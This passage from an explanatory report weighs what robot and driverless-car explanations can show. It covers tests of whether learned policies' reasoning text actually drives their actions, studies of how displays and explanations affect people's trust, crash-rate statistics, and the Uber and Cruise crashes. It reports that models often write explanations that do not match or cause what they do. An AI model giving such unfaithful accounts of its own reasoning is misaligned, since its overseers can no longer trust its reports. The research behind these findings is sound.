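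Success still fell 38.0 points short of normal, although Trinh and colleagues had predicted a gap of only 5 to 15. The wrong instruction may have kept influencing the movements directly, the conflict between the two texts may have confused the policy, or the method of inserting text may have done some harm. The researchers did not test a wrong instruction with no text, so they can't separate the benefit of adding right text from that of removing wrong text. All the attempts took place in simulation.

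When the instruction was correct, the text seemed to make little difference. The robot did as well with gibberish or no text as with accurate text, although with 100 attempts per condition the experiment could have missed a difference of up to about 10 percentage points. In a larger test, Karnik and colleagues used a second model to correct the text as the policy wrote it. The share of accurate statements about whether the robot was holding something rose from 69.3 to 90.2 per cent, but the success rate over 1,509 attempts stayed at about 78 per cent.

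They also checked whether the robot's hand movements matched its text. When the robot announced a grasp or a release, its fingers moved that way during the next ten movements in only 9.0 per cent of cases. They moved the opposite way in 14.9 per cent and barely moved in the rest. Timing may explain some of this, since a robot could write "grasp the bowl" while its hand was still some distance away. Even so, someone reading the text would have learned very little about what the hand was about to do.

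The two experiments are compatible. When the instruction was wrong and the image fitted ten different goals, only the text could supply the right one. When the instruction was right, the policy already had the goal and an image of the objects, so the text added little. Trinh and colleagues had earlier edited the text across forty tasks and found by far the largest effect on the ten where language alone determined the goal. An assessor therefore can't label a robot "faithful" once and for all, because the same text from the same network may determine one choice and not affect the next.

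Karnik and colleagues got a different result with Alpamayo 1.5. Correcting the model's text as it wrote raised the share of accurate traces from 75.9 to 90.0 per cent. On the 300 recorded drives that it had handled worst in simulation, collisions fell from 15.3 to 10.7 per cent. In one scene, the model had written that it should go because the light was green, but that light was for traffic going straight, and the arrow for its own left turn was yellow. With corrected text, it braked. Across all 888 drives, the fall in collisions was small enough to be chance. Even so, the study supports the finding that Alpamayo's text influences its driving, using different scenes and a different method.

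### Corrections from people

The best-known evidence in favour of reasoning traces comes from a physical robot arm whose success on the hardest tasks rose from 32 to 80 per cent when people corrected its trace. When Zawalski and colleagues added the same kind of help to the instructions of two policies that wrote no traces, those policies benefited less.

This gives an assessor reason to believe that a person can steer that robot through its text, which is valuable in itself. It is weaker evidence that the robot's own explanations cause its actions. The remarks contained information the robot lacked, such as where the screwdriver was. A policy may follow text that adds new information but ignore text that repeats what it can already see. DeepThinkVLA seems to behave roughly like this.

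### When a model does as well without the text

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, tested how well driving models plan if they never learn to write reasons. They trained versions of several models with different information missing. Leaving out the reasoning text changed the quality of the planned paths only slightly, but leaving out the car's speed, recent positions and route made the paths much worse. One version with no camera images and no reasoning text planned at least as well as the full version, apparently by extending the car's recent movement.

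These results give serious reason to doubt the models' explanations. If a car can plan its path from its recent movement, a paragraph about pedestrians and traffic lights may have had no part in the decision. But the results don't prove that a model trained to write text doesn't use that text when planning. It might have learned to use the text and reached the same score as the version without text in a different way.

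Song and colleagues suggest a quick test that needs no retraining. An assessor slightly alters the recorded speed or past positions and measures how much worse the plan gets. The plan should barely change if it is based on the road ahead, but may get much worse if it copies recent movement. The test can expose this shortcut, but a model that passes may still be relying on the camera image rather than its text.

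### Making the text part of the choice

A designer can also build a system in which the text has to affect the action. *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem that a robot may write a correct plan to pick up the soup and then grasp the cream cheese. The method generates several possible sequences of movements, simulates the outcome of each, and has a vision-language model choose the sequence whose outcome best matches the written plan. This improved performance by up to 15 per cent over earlier methods on tasks that combined familiar skills in new ways.

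Selecting movements in this way makes the text a cause of what the complete robot does, because a different plan could lead to a different selection. It does not reveal whether the original network used its text. The robot becomes a little more like a BDI agent, in that another part of the program consults a written intention. However, the text can only affect which of the network's proposed movements is selected, so a plan that names the soup won't help if every proposed movement grasps the cream cheese. The method also depends on predicting outcomes correctly.

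### A test for a particular robot

Since results differ between models and even between tasks, an assessor has to test the robot in question, in situations like the one at issue. Suppose a rescue robot with a learned policy writes "battery low, so return to base" and leaves a survivor behind. With a copy of its network and its stored sensor data, an assessor could rerun the decision, keeping everything fixed except what each step changes:

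1. Remove the robot's text and put the same text back. If its choice changes, the editing tool is interfering and needs repair.
2. Put the words in random order. If the robot still leaves, the meaning of the text may not have mattered.
3. Replace the reason with another that fits the scene, such as "person upstairs, so stay". If the text guides the choice, the robot should stay.
4. Restore the original text and change the battery reading to full. If the robot now stays although its text still reads "battery low", the reading must have reached the decision by another route.

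The result of deleting the text is easy to misread. A network might use the text when it is present and the image when it isn't, so the robot would leave in both cases. Replacing the reason avoids this problem, because the text and the image then point to different actions.

| Result | What the assessor may conclude |
|---|---|
| The text and the action usually agree | The text may help to predict the action, but its role as a cause is unknown |
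| The robot does the same without any text | It did not need the text in this situation |
| Scrambled text has the same effect as the original | The effect does not come from the meaning |
| A new reason changes the action to match | The stated reason can steer this choice |
| The action follows a changed fact while the text stays the same | Something other than the text also steers this choice |

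The robot's report would be most believable if its choice followed the new reason in step 3 and was unaffected by the changed battery reading in step 4. A mixed result is more likely, and would mean that the report was one of several causes. The assessor would then have to repeat the steps with other readings and scenes to learn how much the report affected the choice. If the network uses random numbers as it runs, the assessor would also have to repeat each step many times or use the same random numbers every time.

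Nguyen and colleagues came closest to this procedure. They restored, scrambled and replaced the text, and also placed real obstacles in front of a car while keeping its text the same. But their cars were choosing whether to brake, and the robot arms were choosing which object to move. None of these experiments made a robot choose between two goals it had written down, such as staying with a survivor and saving its battery.

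## Whether people judge a robot better when they see its reasons

A firefighter who learns a rescue robot's true reason for leaving a building may still misjudge the robot. They might misunderstand the reason, or find it so reassuring that they don't check whether the building is empty. Researchers have tested whether displays and explanations help, but their studies measure different outcomes, and a robot can do well on one and badly on another.

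| Outcome | How a study can measure it | What it would mean for the firefighter |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate understanding | Mark people's accounts of the robot against its program | They know it left because its battery was low |
| Felt understanding | Ask people whether they understand the robot | They feel sure they know why it left |
| Trust | Ask people how reliable or competent it seems | They believe it searches well |
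| Calibrated trust | Compare people's trust with how often the robot is right | They trust its searches of open rooms more than its searches under rubble |

*Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* defines calibration as the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. A questionnaire about trust can't show whether people trust a system too much or too little unless there is also independent evidence of how well the system performs.

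### Watching R5 with and without its display

Wortham and colleagues tested whether strangers understood their R5 robot better if they could see which of its drives was active. In the first experiment, 45 people watched a five-minute video of R5 moving around a pen and meeting a researcher. About half saw a version with the ABOD3 display. In the second, 55 adult visitors to a science museum in Bristol watched the real robot beside a large monitor, which the researchers turned on for some periods and off for others.

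Viewers then described in their own words what the robot's task was, why its lights flashed and what the person was doing. One researcher, who did not know which viewers had seen the display, gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points.

| Average result | Online, no display | Online, display | Museum, no display | Museum, display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, out of 6 | 1.86 | 3.39 | 1.89 | 3.52 |
| Said they understood what the robot was trying to do | 68% | 74% | 50% | 89% |
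| Said the robot was "thinking" | 36% | 65% | 46% | 56% |
| Intelligence, from 1 to 5 | 2.64 | 2.74 | 2.96 | 3.15 |

The display made people's answers much more accurate in both experiments, and the gains were very unlikely to be due to chance. In the museum, it also increased people's sense that they understood the robot's aim. Online, not many more people felt that they understood when they saw the display. More than two thirds of the online viewers without it already said they understood, although their answers earned less than a third of the points on average. A designer who only asked online viewers whether they understood would have concluded that the display barely worked.

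More online viewers said R5 was thinking when they saw the display, although Wortham and colleagues had expected it to make people describe the robot in less human terms. The result was only just statistically significant, and the museum experiment did not replicate it. The researchers suggest that people assume moving around a room is easy and were surprised by how many steps it involves. Viewers did not rate the robot as more intelligent, so by "thinking" they may have meant only that more was going on inside it than they had assumed.

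Many people were still confused after seeing the display. Some viewers with science or engineering degrees thought R5 was making a 3D map or looking for certain colours. Scores also varied more among people who had the display, which suggests that it helped some much more than others.

The museum scores are slightly uncertain because the published table gives them out of 6, but four questions worth 2 points each would make the maximum 8. The researchers had dropped an ambiguous question from the online results, but they reworded it and counted it in the museum. The comparison between people with and without the display holds on either scale.

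A bigger limitation is that a single person marked all the answers. The display also named the drives, so a viewer could have earned points by repeating the words "Detect Human" from the screen. The result may not hold for robots more complex than R5. Still, the experiments give good evidence that someone new to a simple robot can learn something true about it from a display that nobody has explained to them.

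The spoken version that Wortham and Rogers tested improved understanding about as much as the display did, but it had no significant effect on people's emotional response. According to Wortham's thesis, people who watched the robot on video were much more confident that they understood it when they heard it talk. They may have been overconfident, since average accuracy never rose above 59 per cent in any of the thesis's experiments. Wortham suggests that talking robots might deceive people more easily than silent ones.

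### Full, short or no explanations

People who understand a robot better do not necessarily trust it more. In *Robot transparency, trust and utility*, Wortham and Theodorou reviewed earlier research and found that the relationship is complex, particularly outside industry. Winikoff's 2026 study of contrastive explanations is a good example.

Winikoff collected 161 survey responses and analysed 104, excluding those from people who failed at least one attention check or gave inconsistent answers about trust. Each participant read three scenarios about a pancake-making robot and three about a search-and-rescue drone. One group received the full list of reasons for each action, another a shorter contrastive answer, and a third no explanation.

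| Explanation | Median trust in the pancake robot, from 1 to 5 | Median trust in the drone, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 3.5 | 3.67 |
| None | 3.33 | 3.5 |
| Full | 3.0 or 3.17 | 3.17 or 3.0 |

The paper swaps the two medians for full explanations between one passage and another, but full explanations come last either way. People trusted both systems significantly more with contrastive explanations than with full ones. Neither kind produced significantly more trust than no explanation.

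In two of the six scenarios, participants who had read full explanations were less confident than those who had read none that the system had done what it should. Winikoff suspects that long or complicated explanations put people off. Nair, Rossi and Rossi similarly found, in *Impact of Explanations on Transparency in Human Robot Interaction*, that short explanations given as a robot worked scored highest for transparency among people who watched it fold and move clothes.

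Another likely reason is that participants in Winikoff's survey already knew most of what the explanations contained. Every group first read a description of the situation, which stated, for instance, that the first side of the pancake was ready and that the robot had a spatula. The full explanation for flipping the pancake repeated both facts and added that the robot wanted to make pancakes. Wang and colleagues' kitchen survey found that people mainly want explanations for actions that surprise them, and few people would be surprised to see a robot flip a pancake that was ready.

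This helps to explain why Winikoff's results don't contradict those from R5. Without the display, people could judge R5 only by its movements, so the display gave viewers new information, and the researchers scored what people had learned. Winikoff's participants already had most of the facts, and the survey asked mostly about their attitudes, though it also had them rate their own understanding. Someone could understand a robot better after a full explanation and trust it less because of what they learned.

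Lower confidence in a robot is a mistake only if the robot was right. The pancake robot clearly was, so people who came to doubt it after reading its reasons were judging it less accurately. Full explanations also lowered confidence in one other scenario, where the drone went to recharge instead of guiding a first responder, but that case is more debatable. The drone's explanation did not mention the responder, so a reader might reasonably conclude that it had neglected its task.

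Winikoff describes the systems as trustworthy, so the study can't show whether explanations would help people notice an untrustworthy system. The results for individual scenarios are also less reliable than those for trust, because Winikoff tested six scenarios separately with about 35 people in each group, which makes a chance result more likely.

### When the robot makes mistakes

People can misjudge an unreliable robot if they see only what it does. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026), people watched videos of a robot handling objects and then chose to bet on either the robot or a coin flip. Some failures, such as slips, made them less willing to bet on the robot. But if the robot eventually succeeded, its earlier failures made no detectable difference. A robot that recovers from a failure deserves some credit, but probably not as much as one that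 never fails. Knowing why it failed could help people decide how much credit to give it.

In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) tested what happens when a robot talks about its failures. In their laboratory, 54 people took turns with a one-armed robot to place the pieces of six puzzles. In three of the puzzles, the robot froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place, or moved its arm as if carrying a piece that it had failed to pick up. It then carried on without comment, said vaguely that something might have gone wrong, or named the problem and apologised. When it named a misplaced piece or a failed pick-up, it also corrected the mistake.

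For those two failures, people trusted the robot significantly more if it acknowledged the problem than if it said nothing. Naming the exact cause and fixing the mistake did not raise trust significantly more than a vague admission did, although an experiment of this size could have missed a modest difference. When the robot froze, none of the responses made a significant difference.

Some of the extra trust was reasonable, because a robot that notices its own mistakes needs less watching. But the questionnaire measured how reliable, consistent, competent and skilled people thought the robot was, and the researchers had programmed it to fail equally often whatever it said afterwards. A vague apology seems to have improved people's opinion of the robot's skills without giving them any evidence about those skills. The experiment also can't show whether explanations help people catch errors,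 because people could already see that a piece was in the wrong place.

A bad explanation can lower trust. In *What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman and Kirsh, 2024), 232 people took simulated rides in a driverless car that explained its decisions. They rated the car's driving as worse when the explanations contained errors, although it drove identically. On a scale from 1 to 10, their preference for relying on the car fell from 3.65 with accurate explanations to 2.43 with a low level of error and 1.60 with a high level (*Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems*, 2025).

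Whether those passengers judged badly depends on whether the explanations faithfully described how the car made its decisions. If a car labels a cyclist as a lamp post and uses that label to choose its path, the mistake is a reason to doubt its driving. But a passenger can't tell whether the car uses the label that way.

### Doubting the robot and following it anyway

Even an explanation that makes people suspicious may not change what they do. In *Who Should I Believe?*, Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025) showed 176 people a video in which a healthcare robot tells its user to take medication at 4 pm, but the user remembers the time as 5 pm. In one version the robot just repeats its information, while in the other it explains where the information came from, citing records that mention an iPad and the family's shared account.

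The explanation changed what people thought had happened. The share who blamed the user, for example for misremembering, fell from 50 to 22 per cent, while the share who thought somebody else had changed the robot's information rose from 5 to 35 per cent. But the explanation had no significant effect on people's trust in the robot or on which time they chose. Of those who picked one of the two times, 68 per cent chose the robot's.

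The explanation may have made people more cautious. In the published counts, 63 per cent followed the robot with the explanation, compared with 73 per cent without it. That gap could easily be due to chance, but people's suspicions also suggest greater caution.

| Most likely cause of the disagreement | Followed the robot |
|---|---|
| The user | 87% |
| The robot | 46% |
| Someone else had changed the information | 34% |

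A third of the participants who suspected someone else's interference still followed the robot, which the researchers regard as over-trust. They may be right, and the result is worrying for a home where an abusive partner could alter the schedule. But an experiment needs a right answer to measure over-trust properly, and these participants never learned which time was correct. A relative might have updated the schedule after speaking to a doctor, in which case following the robot would have been sensible.

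### Catching bad advice

The best evidence of this kind comes from experiments in which software recommends a vehicle and people decide whether to agree. The software gives advice rather than explaining its own actions as a robot would, but the experimenters know when it is wrong. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025), students chose between two uninhabited vehicles for each mission in a series. The better choice depended on travel time, fuel, how easily others could spot the vehicle, and route conditions such as rain. The software recommended the right vehicle 80 per cent of the time.

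In one condition, people saw only how much weight the software gave to each factor. In another, they also saw how it had scored each vehicle. If the software had left out rain on a route, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not in the calculation, so an attentive person could find the mistake.

The researchers pooled the results of six of their experiments. When people saw more of the software's reasoning, they accepted good advice more often, decided faster and trusted the software more. They did not get better at rejecting bad advice, and they became more inclined to agree with whatever it recommended.

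Oddly, they also became better at telling good advice from bad by the standard measure, known as sensitivity. Researchers calculate sensitivity and bias from how often people agree with right and wrong advice:

`sensitivity = z(agreement with right advice) − z(agreement with wrong advice)`

`bias = −½ × [z(agreement with right advice) + z(agreement with wrong advice)]`

Here z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0. A more negative bias means a stronger tendency to agree. In the first of the two 2025 experiments, people agreed with 88 per cent of the right advice, and with 92 per cent when they saw more of the reasoning. Suppose they had agreed with 40 per cent of the wrong advice in both conditions.

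| | Less reasoning shown | More reasoning shown |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with right advice | 88% | 92% |
| Agreed with wrong advice (assumed) | 40% | 40% |
| Sensitivity | 1.43 | 1.66 |
| Bias | −0.46 | −0.58 |

Sensitivity improves because people follow good advice more often. Over 100 missions, they would follow it about three more times, but they would reject bad advice no more often than before. This is a real benefit if all wrong choices are equally harmful, but it helps little if following bad advice can kill someone and rejecting good advice only wastes time.

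Some obvious remedies have not worked. Tatasciore and colleagues let people choose when to see the fuller reasoning, hoping they would study it more carefully. People chose it for only 41 per cent of missions, and their decisions were no more accurate than when the researchers chose for them. In an earlier experiment, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, 2024) showed people how confident the software was in its advice, but this did not improve their decisions either.

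Leaving out the recommendation has mixed effects. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, gave 142 students a similar task, sometimes with a recommended vehicle and sometimes without. Without a recommendation, students who saw the software's calculations were better at telling whether those calculations were accurate, probably because they had to use them. But students chose the right vehicle more often when they had the recommendation. Leaving it out might therefore help people notice more errors but lead to worse decisions overall.

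*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports a more hopeful result from fact-checking, where people judged whether statements were true with help from an AI assistant. Some forms of help that included the assistant's verdict improved accuracy the most when the verdict was right and reduced it the most when the verdict was wrong. Showing people only the evidence the assistant had found, alongside ordinary search results, raised their accuracy from 71.3 to 79.3 per cent when the assistant was right and did not significantly affect it when the assistant was wrong. A rescue robot could similarly show a firefighter its camera and heat images before its conclusion that the building is empty. None of these experiments tested this with a robot, and a firefighter may not have time to study the images.

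People don't always watch a robot less closely when they trust it. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) reports an experiment in which supervisors were stricter with a competent robot than with an incompetent one. The researchers suggest that people expected more of the competent robot and stepped in at the first sign of trouble, but gave the incompetent one the benefit of the doubt until it was clearly about to fail. If so, a display that made an incompetent robot's aims look sensible could lead people to stop it later.

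These experiments mostly tested whether people notice wrong facts, wrong calculations and clumsy movements. A bad ranking of goals might be much easier to catch than these errors when the robot states its reason. A firefighter can object to "one person upstairs, battery low, returning to base" just from reading it, but would need some evidence about the building to doubt "building empty".

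## Whether a record of safe behaviour is enough without reasons

A fire service could count how often its robot left someone behind instead of trying to judge the robot's reasons. The service would keep using the robot if it left fewer people behind than human search crews did. Rescue robots are used too rarely to produce much data like this. Driverless cars have covered enough miles for researchers to compare them with human drivers, so they offer the best test of whether a good record is enough.

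### The case for counting harm

A count of injuries works for any design, whether a car follows handwritten plans or runs on a neural network, and it requires no access to the software. Nor does a plausible explanation from the car lower the count. Xiaomi's ORION wrote text about braking whose meaning did not guide its braking, but its crash total would be the same whatever it wrote. The count also measures what people mostly care about, since sound reasons for a car's actions don't lessen the harm to a pedestrian it hits. Governments license human drivers in much the same way, by having an examiner watch them drive without asking for the reasoning behind each turn of the wheel.

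Behaviour can also be evidence before a robot goes into service. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* that independent testers should assess how cars behave. They tried their method on Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a test track at the University of Michigan. The system showed 6 of the 14 driving skills they tested and crashed about three times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the average human rate. The tests also exposed previously unknown dangerous situations. These results would be enough for an assessor to keep the system off public roads without knowing the reasons for its behaviour.

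### What the crash figures show

Waymo has the longest record. A peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver. Compared with human drivers in the same areas, Waymo's cars had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, 92 per cent fewer with pedestrians and 82 per cent fewer with cyclists. Waymo has since published figures for 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. Its cars had about 3 crashes that caused serious injury or death, compared with about 58 expected at the human rate.

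*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), also found a large difference between the crash rates of Waymo's driverless cars and human drivers. Until a rule change in June 2025, companies had to tell the federal regulator about scrapes that a human driver would never report to the police. The researchers therefore read the descriptions of 736 crashes and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22 per cent of them. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes, a rate 68 per cent below that of human drivers. Their rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower.

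Insurance claims show a similar pattern. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for injuries than human drivers.

The size of the advantage still depends on which human drivers the researchers choose, as the figures for injury crashes in San Francisco show.

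| Source | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Teoh and colleagues | 0.31 | 1.27 | −76% |

Waymo's estimate of the human crash rate is about five times that of Teoh and colleagues. Waymo raised its estimate to allow for unreported crashes, and gave more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most. Teoh and colleagues used police reports from the whole urban area, and covered an earlier period. Both choices are defensible, and Waymo's cars have a much lower crash rate than human drivers by either estimate.

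Some of the advantage comes from the fact that nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, so they had no occupants to injure. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so Teoh and colleagues warn that doing better than that average does not by itself make a car safe.

Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, complains in the Colorado Department of Transportation's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people have expected driverless cars to be flawless "while quietly accepting" the human record. His complaint is reasonable on the available figures. Refusing to allow Waymo's cars until the company could explain every decision would probably cause more injuries than it prevented.

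But other companies can't yet make the same argument, because only Waymo publishes the mileage needed to calculate a rate. An overall rate can also hide a weakness. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) describes an earlier study of 2,100 vehicles with full or partial automation. Accidents with automated vehicles were less likely than accidents with human drivers in most matched situations, but 5.25 times as frequent at dawn or dusk and about twice as frequent during turns. An engineer can use these figures to decide which situations to investigate, but not to determine whether the cameras, the predictions or the choice of manoeuvre were at fault.

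### Three hundred million miles without a death

Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so learning anything about them takes a far longer record. According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), human drivers in the United States have about 1.1 to 1.4 fatal crashes per 100 million miles.

Suppose a regulator wants 95 per cent confidence that a driverless car is involved in fewer than one death per 100 million miles. If deaths happen independently and at a constant rate r, the chance of seeing none in n miles is

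`P(no deaths) = e^(−rn)`

The regulator has to rule out a car that is just barely unacceptable, with a rate of exactly one per 100 million. Such a car could get through a short trial by luck. The trial must be long enough that it would do so only 5 per cent of the time:

`e^(−n ÷ 100 million) = 0.05`

`n = 100 million × ln 20 ≈ 300 million miles`

Any death during the trial makes it longer.

| Deaths during the trial | Miles needed for the same confidence |
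|---|---|
| 0 | 300 million |
| 1 | 474 million |
| 2 | 630 million |

A good car could easily fail a test that requires 300 million miles without a death, since a car with half the maximum death rate would have only a 22 per cent chance of passing. Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven far enough to draw conclusions about deaths alone, and it counts them together with serious injuries.

The calculation also assumes that the car stays the same. Waymo's 271.3 million miles come from many versions of its software, which the company combines because splitting them would leave too few miles for each. Its total was 170.7 million at the end of 2025, so it added roughly 100 million in the next six months. At that pace, one version would need about a year and a half to cover 300 million miles. A single update can introduce a new fault, as the August 2025 release did when it led Waymo's cars to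 drive past school buses.

If a software update changes only how a car parks, the car's earlier record at intersections should still count. But to argue this, engineers have to know which parts of the software control the car at intersections and show that the update didn't change them. Someone who had only the crash record couldn't tell which of the earlier miles still applied.

More frequent harms are easier to track. By Waymo's figures, human drivers have 0.21 crashes causing serious injury or death per million miles. By the same calculation, a new version would need to drive only about 14 million miles without such a crash to show that it was doing better than human drivers on this measure. Waymo's fleet could cover that distance in less than a month, so a regulator could realistically judge each version by its behaviour for these crashes.

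Most robots will never have a record like this. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a rescue robot abandons survivors in fewer than 1 in 100 searches, a fire service would need 299 searches with survivors present in which the robot abandoned nobody. Those searches would also have to resemble the next one. The robot arm that had reliably put soup in a basket became unreliable when researchers moved the basket five centimetres.

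Engineers can replace some of the miles with well-chosen tests. *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems* estimates a car's accident rate from 118 test cases of 15 seconds each, about half an hour of driving. The accuracy of the estimate depends on which cases are chosen. In *Certifiable Trust in Autonomous Systems* (2017), which is mainly about military systems, Lyons, Clark and colleagues doubted that anyone could test an autonomous system exhaustively. They wanted certifiers to test the system in varied scenarios and to see its goals and how it understands its situation. The death of a pedestrian in Arizona the following year shows why a certifier might want both the tests and this information.

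### Why the Uber car did not brake

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The National Transportation Safety Board used the car's data to reconstruct how its software had classified her and predicted her path.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Expected movement |
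|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None predicted; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between the two predictions above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
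| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Each time the software reclassified the woman, it discarded her earlier positions and so lost the evidence that she was moving steadily across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people who cross away from a crosswalk.

Uber's software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car could avoid the pedestrian only by braking harder than its designers permitted. The software then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent, needless manoeuvres, and it relied on the person in the driver's seat to take over. When the second ended, the car still could not avoid her within its braking limit. The design did not allow full braking just to soften a collision, so the software sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gradually.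 The car was travelling at 39 miles per hour just before it hit her.

For that last second, the car came close to knowingly doing harm, in the limited engineering sense that its software had detected a collision course and withheld braking.

Uber's earlier record gave little warning of this. Its cars had driven the 11.2-mile route about 50,000 times, a total of about 560,000 miles. Across all its test sites, Uber had recorded 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode. Another vehicle had hit the test car in 33 of them, and the test car had not hit a pedestrian in any. Someone who favours judging robots by their behaviour could fairly reply that 560,000 miles is far too few, and that the people in the driver's seats may have prevented other crashes.

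That defender could also point out that a simple track test would have exposed the danger without any logs, provided the testers had thought to include a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, the case the designers had left out. They could have moved a dummy with a bicycle across a dark road and watched the car fail to brake. But they would still not have known whether to repair the sensors, the predictions or the brakes. The logs showed that the sensors had worked and that the predictions and brakes needed repair.

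Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object, and to brake as hard as its limit allowed even when braking could not prevent a collision. Uber said the new version would have recognised the woman and begun braking more than four seconds before the original impact (Fortune, 2019).

The logs recorded that the software had labelled her a bicycle, but not what in the sensor data produced that label. The car's reasons also did not explain the whole accident. The woman in the driver's seat was streaming a television show on her phone, which investigators learned from an inward-facing camera and the phone's records. The NTSB also criticised Uber's poor oversight of its operators and its inadequate safety culture, neither of which would appear in any robot's list of beliefs and goals.

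### Why the Cruise car moved again

The Cruise car that struck a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023 stood still for about a twentieth of a second before it moved off with her underneath. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the car's decision to move from two reports Cruise commissioned, one from a law firm and one from engineers.

The car was pulling over because its software had mistaken the impact for a side collision, partly because the car's body hid the woman from its laser sensors. The decision to pull over also rested on an error about the car's location. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the software failed to recognise that the car was already in the lane beside the kerb. A side camera had the woman's legs in view the whole time, and the software briefly detected them but did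 not classify or track them.

The car stopped after dragging her about 20 feet because its software had registered a slipping wheel and treated it as a fault in the car. Had it not done so, the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet. A witness could easily have thought that the car had stopped because it detected her. Stopping was the right action, but the reason for it gives no assurance that the car would stop for the next person trapped underneath.

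Cruise's chief executive kept the fleet running at first. Koopman reports that the executive called the crash an extremely rare event and cited the company's overall safety record. This argument relies on past behaviour, and the crash may well have been rare. But every car with Cruise's software could have repeated the mistake, whereas a human driver's strange mistake doesn't give other drivers the same fault. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles a month after the crash. The case for the recall rested on what caused the crash, since one crash could hardly have changed the fleet's statistics.

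Cruise's one-day and ten-day reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, and only its 30-day report included it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles maintained that Cruise had also not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash, and it suspended the company's driverless permits on October 24.

It is harder to say how far Cruise meant to mislead regulators. The law firm found that Cruise had played, or tried to play, a video of the dragging at its meetings with them. Connection problems kept some regulators from seeing it, and nobody from Cruise pointed out the dragging. ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision* quotes the firm's conclusion that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead. But the firm was working for Cruise and its owner, General Motors, and Smith (2024) notes that the firm's report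 contained nothing about General Motors' internal discussions. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* reports that Cruise later accepted responsibility for giving NHTSA a false record intended to influence its investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000.

Cruise's reports left out 20 feet of movement, which is a fact about behaviour. This weakens the claim that a plausible story can't distort a record of behaviour. Even a regulator that ignored reasons would depend on somebody's honest account of what the robot did, unless it could get the recordings itself.

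### Failures that crash rates miss

The NTSB's 2026 investigation of the Waymo car that passed a school bus in Austin also centred on how the car made its decision, which relied on a remote worker's wrong answer. A crash rate is a poor guide to this kind of failure because passing a school bus doesn't raise the rate until a car hits someone. Regulators can also count violations, but they have to know in advance which ones to count.

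Even when crash statistics include a crash, they don't show how well the car responded. Teoh and colleagues mention another NTSB investigation from 2026, into a Waymo car that hit a nine-year-old child in a school zone and caused minor injuries. The car may have detected the child at once and braked well enough to prevent something worse, or it may have detected the child late and been lucky. A table of crash rates would record one pedestrian injury in either case, though only the second would call for a repair.

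### Whether it will happen again

Someone choosing between a Waymo car and a human driver, or an insurer setting a price, needs to know how often harm occurs. Waymo's record over hundreds of millions of miles is better evidence of that than an account of the car's reasoning, which would add little to the figures.

An investigator needs the robot's reasons to find out what went wrong, and usually needs both reasons and behaviour to judge whether it will happen again. Knowing the cause helps the investigator choose which situations to test, and the tests show whether the repair works in them. Volvo ran a similar kind of test after the Tempe crash. Its emergency braking had been inactive because Uber's system was in control, so Volvo simulated what the braking would have done in 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and slowed to below 10 miles per hour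 in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the result is optimistic. But a regulator could ask for a similar test of any repaired robot, with variations chosen to test the belief or priority that had failed.

Better mileage data would answer some of the remaining questions. Teoh and colleagues want every company to report its miles by month, by place and by whether a human was supervising. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) adds that the present system can't support continuous monitoring of a large expansion. If companies also had to report the software version, regulators could see whether an update had changed the injury rate, at least for large fleets.

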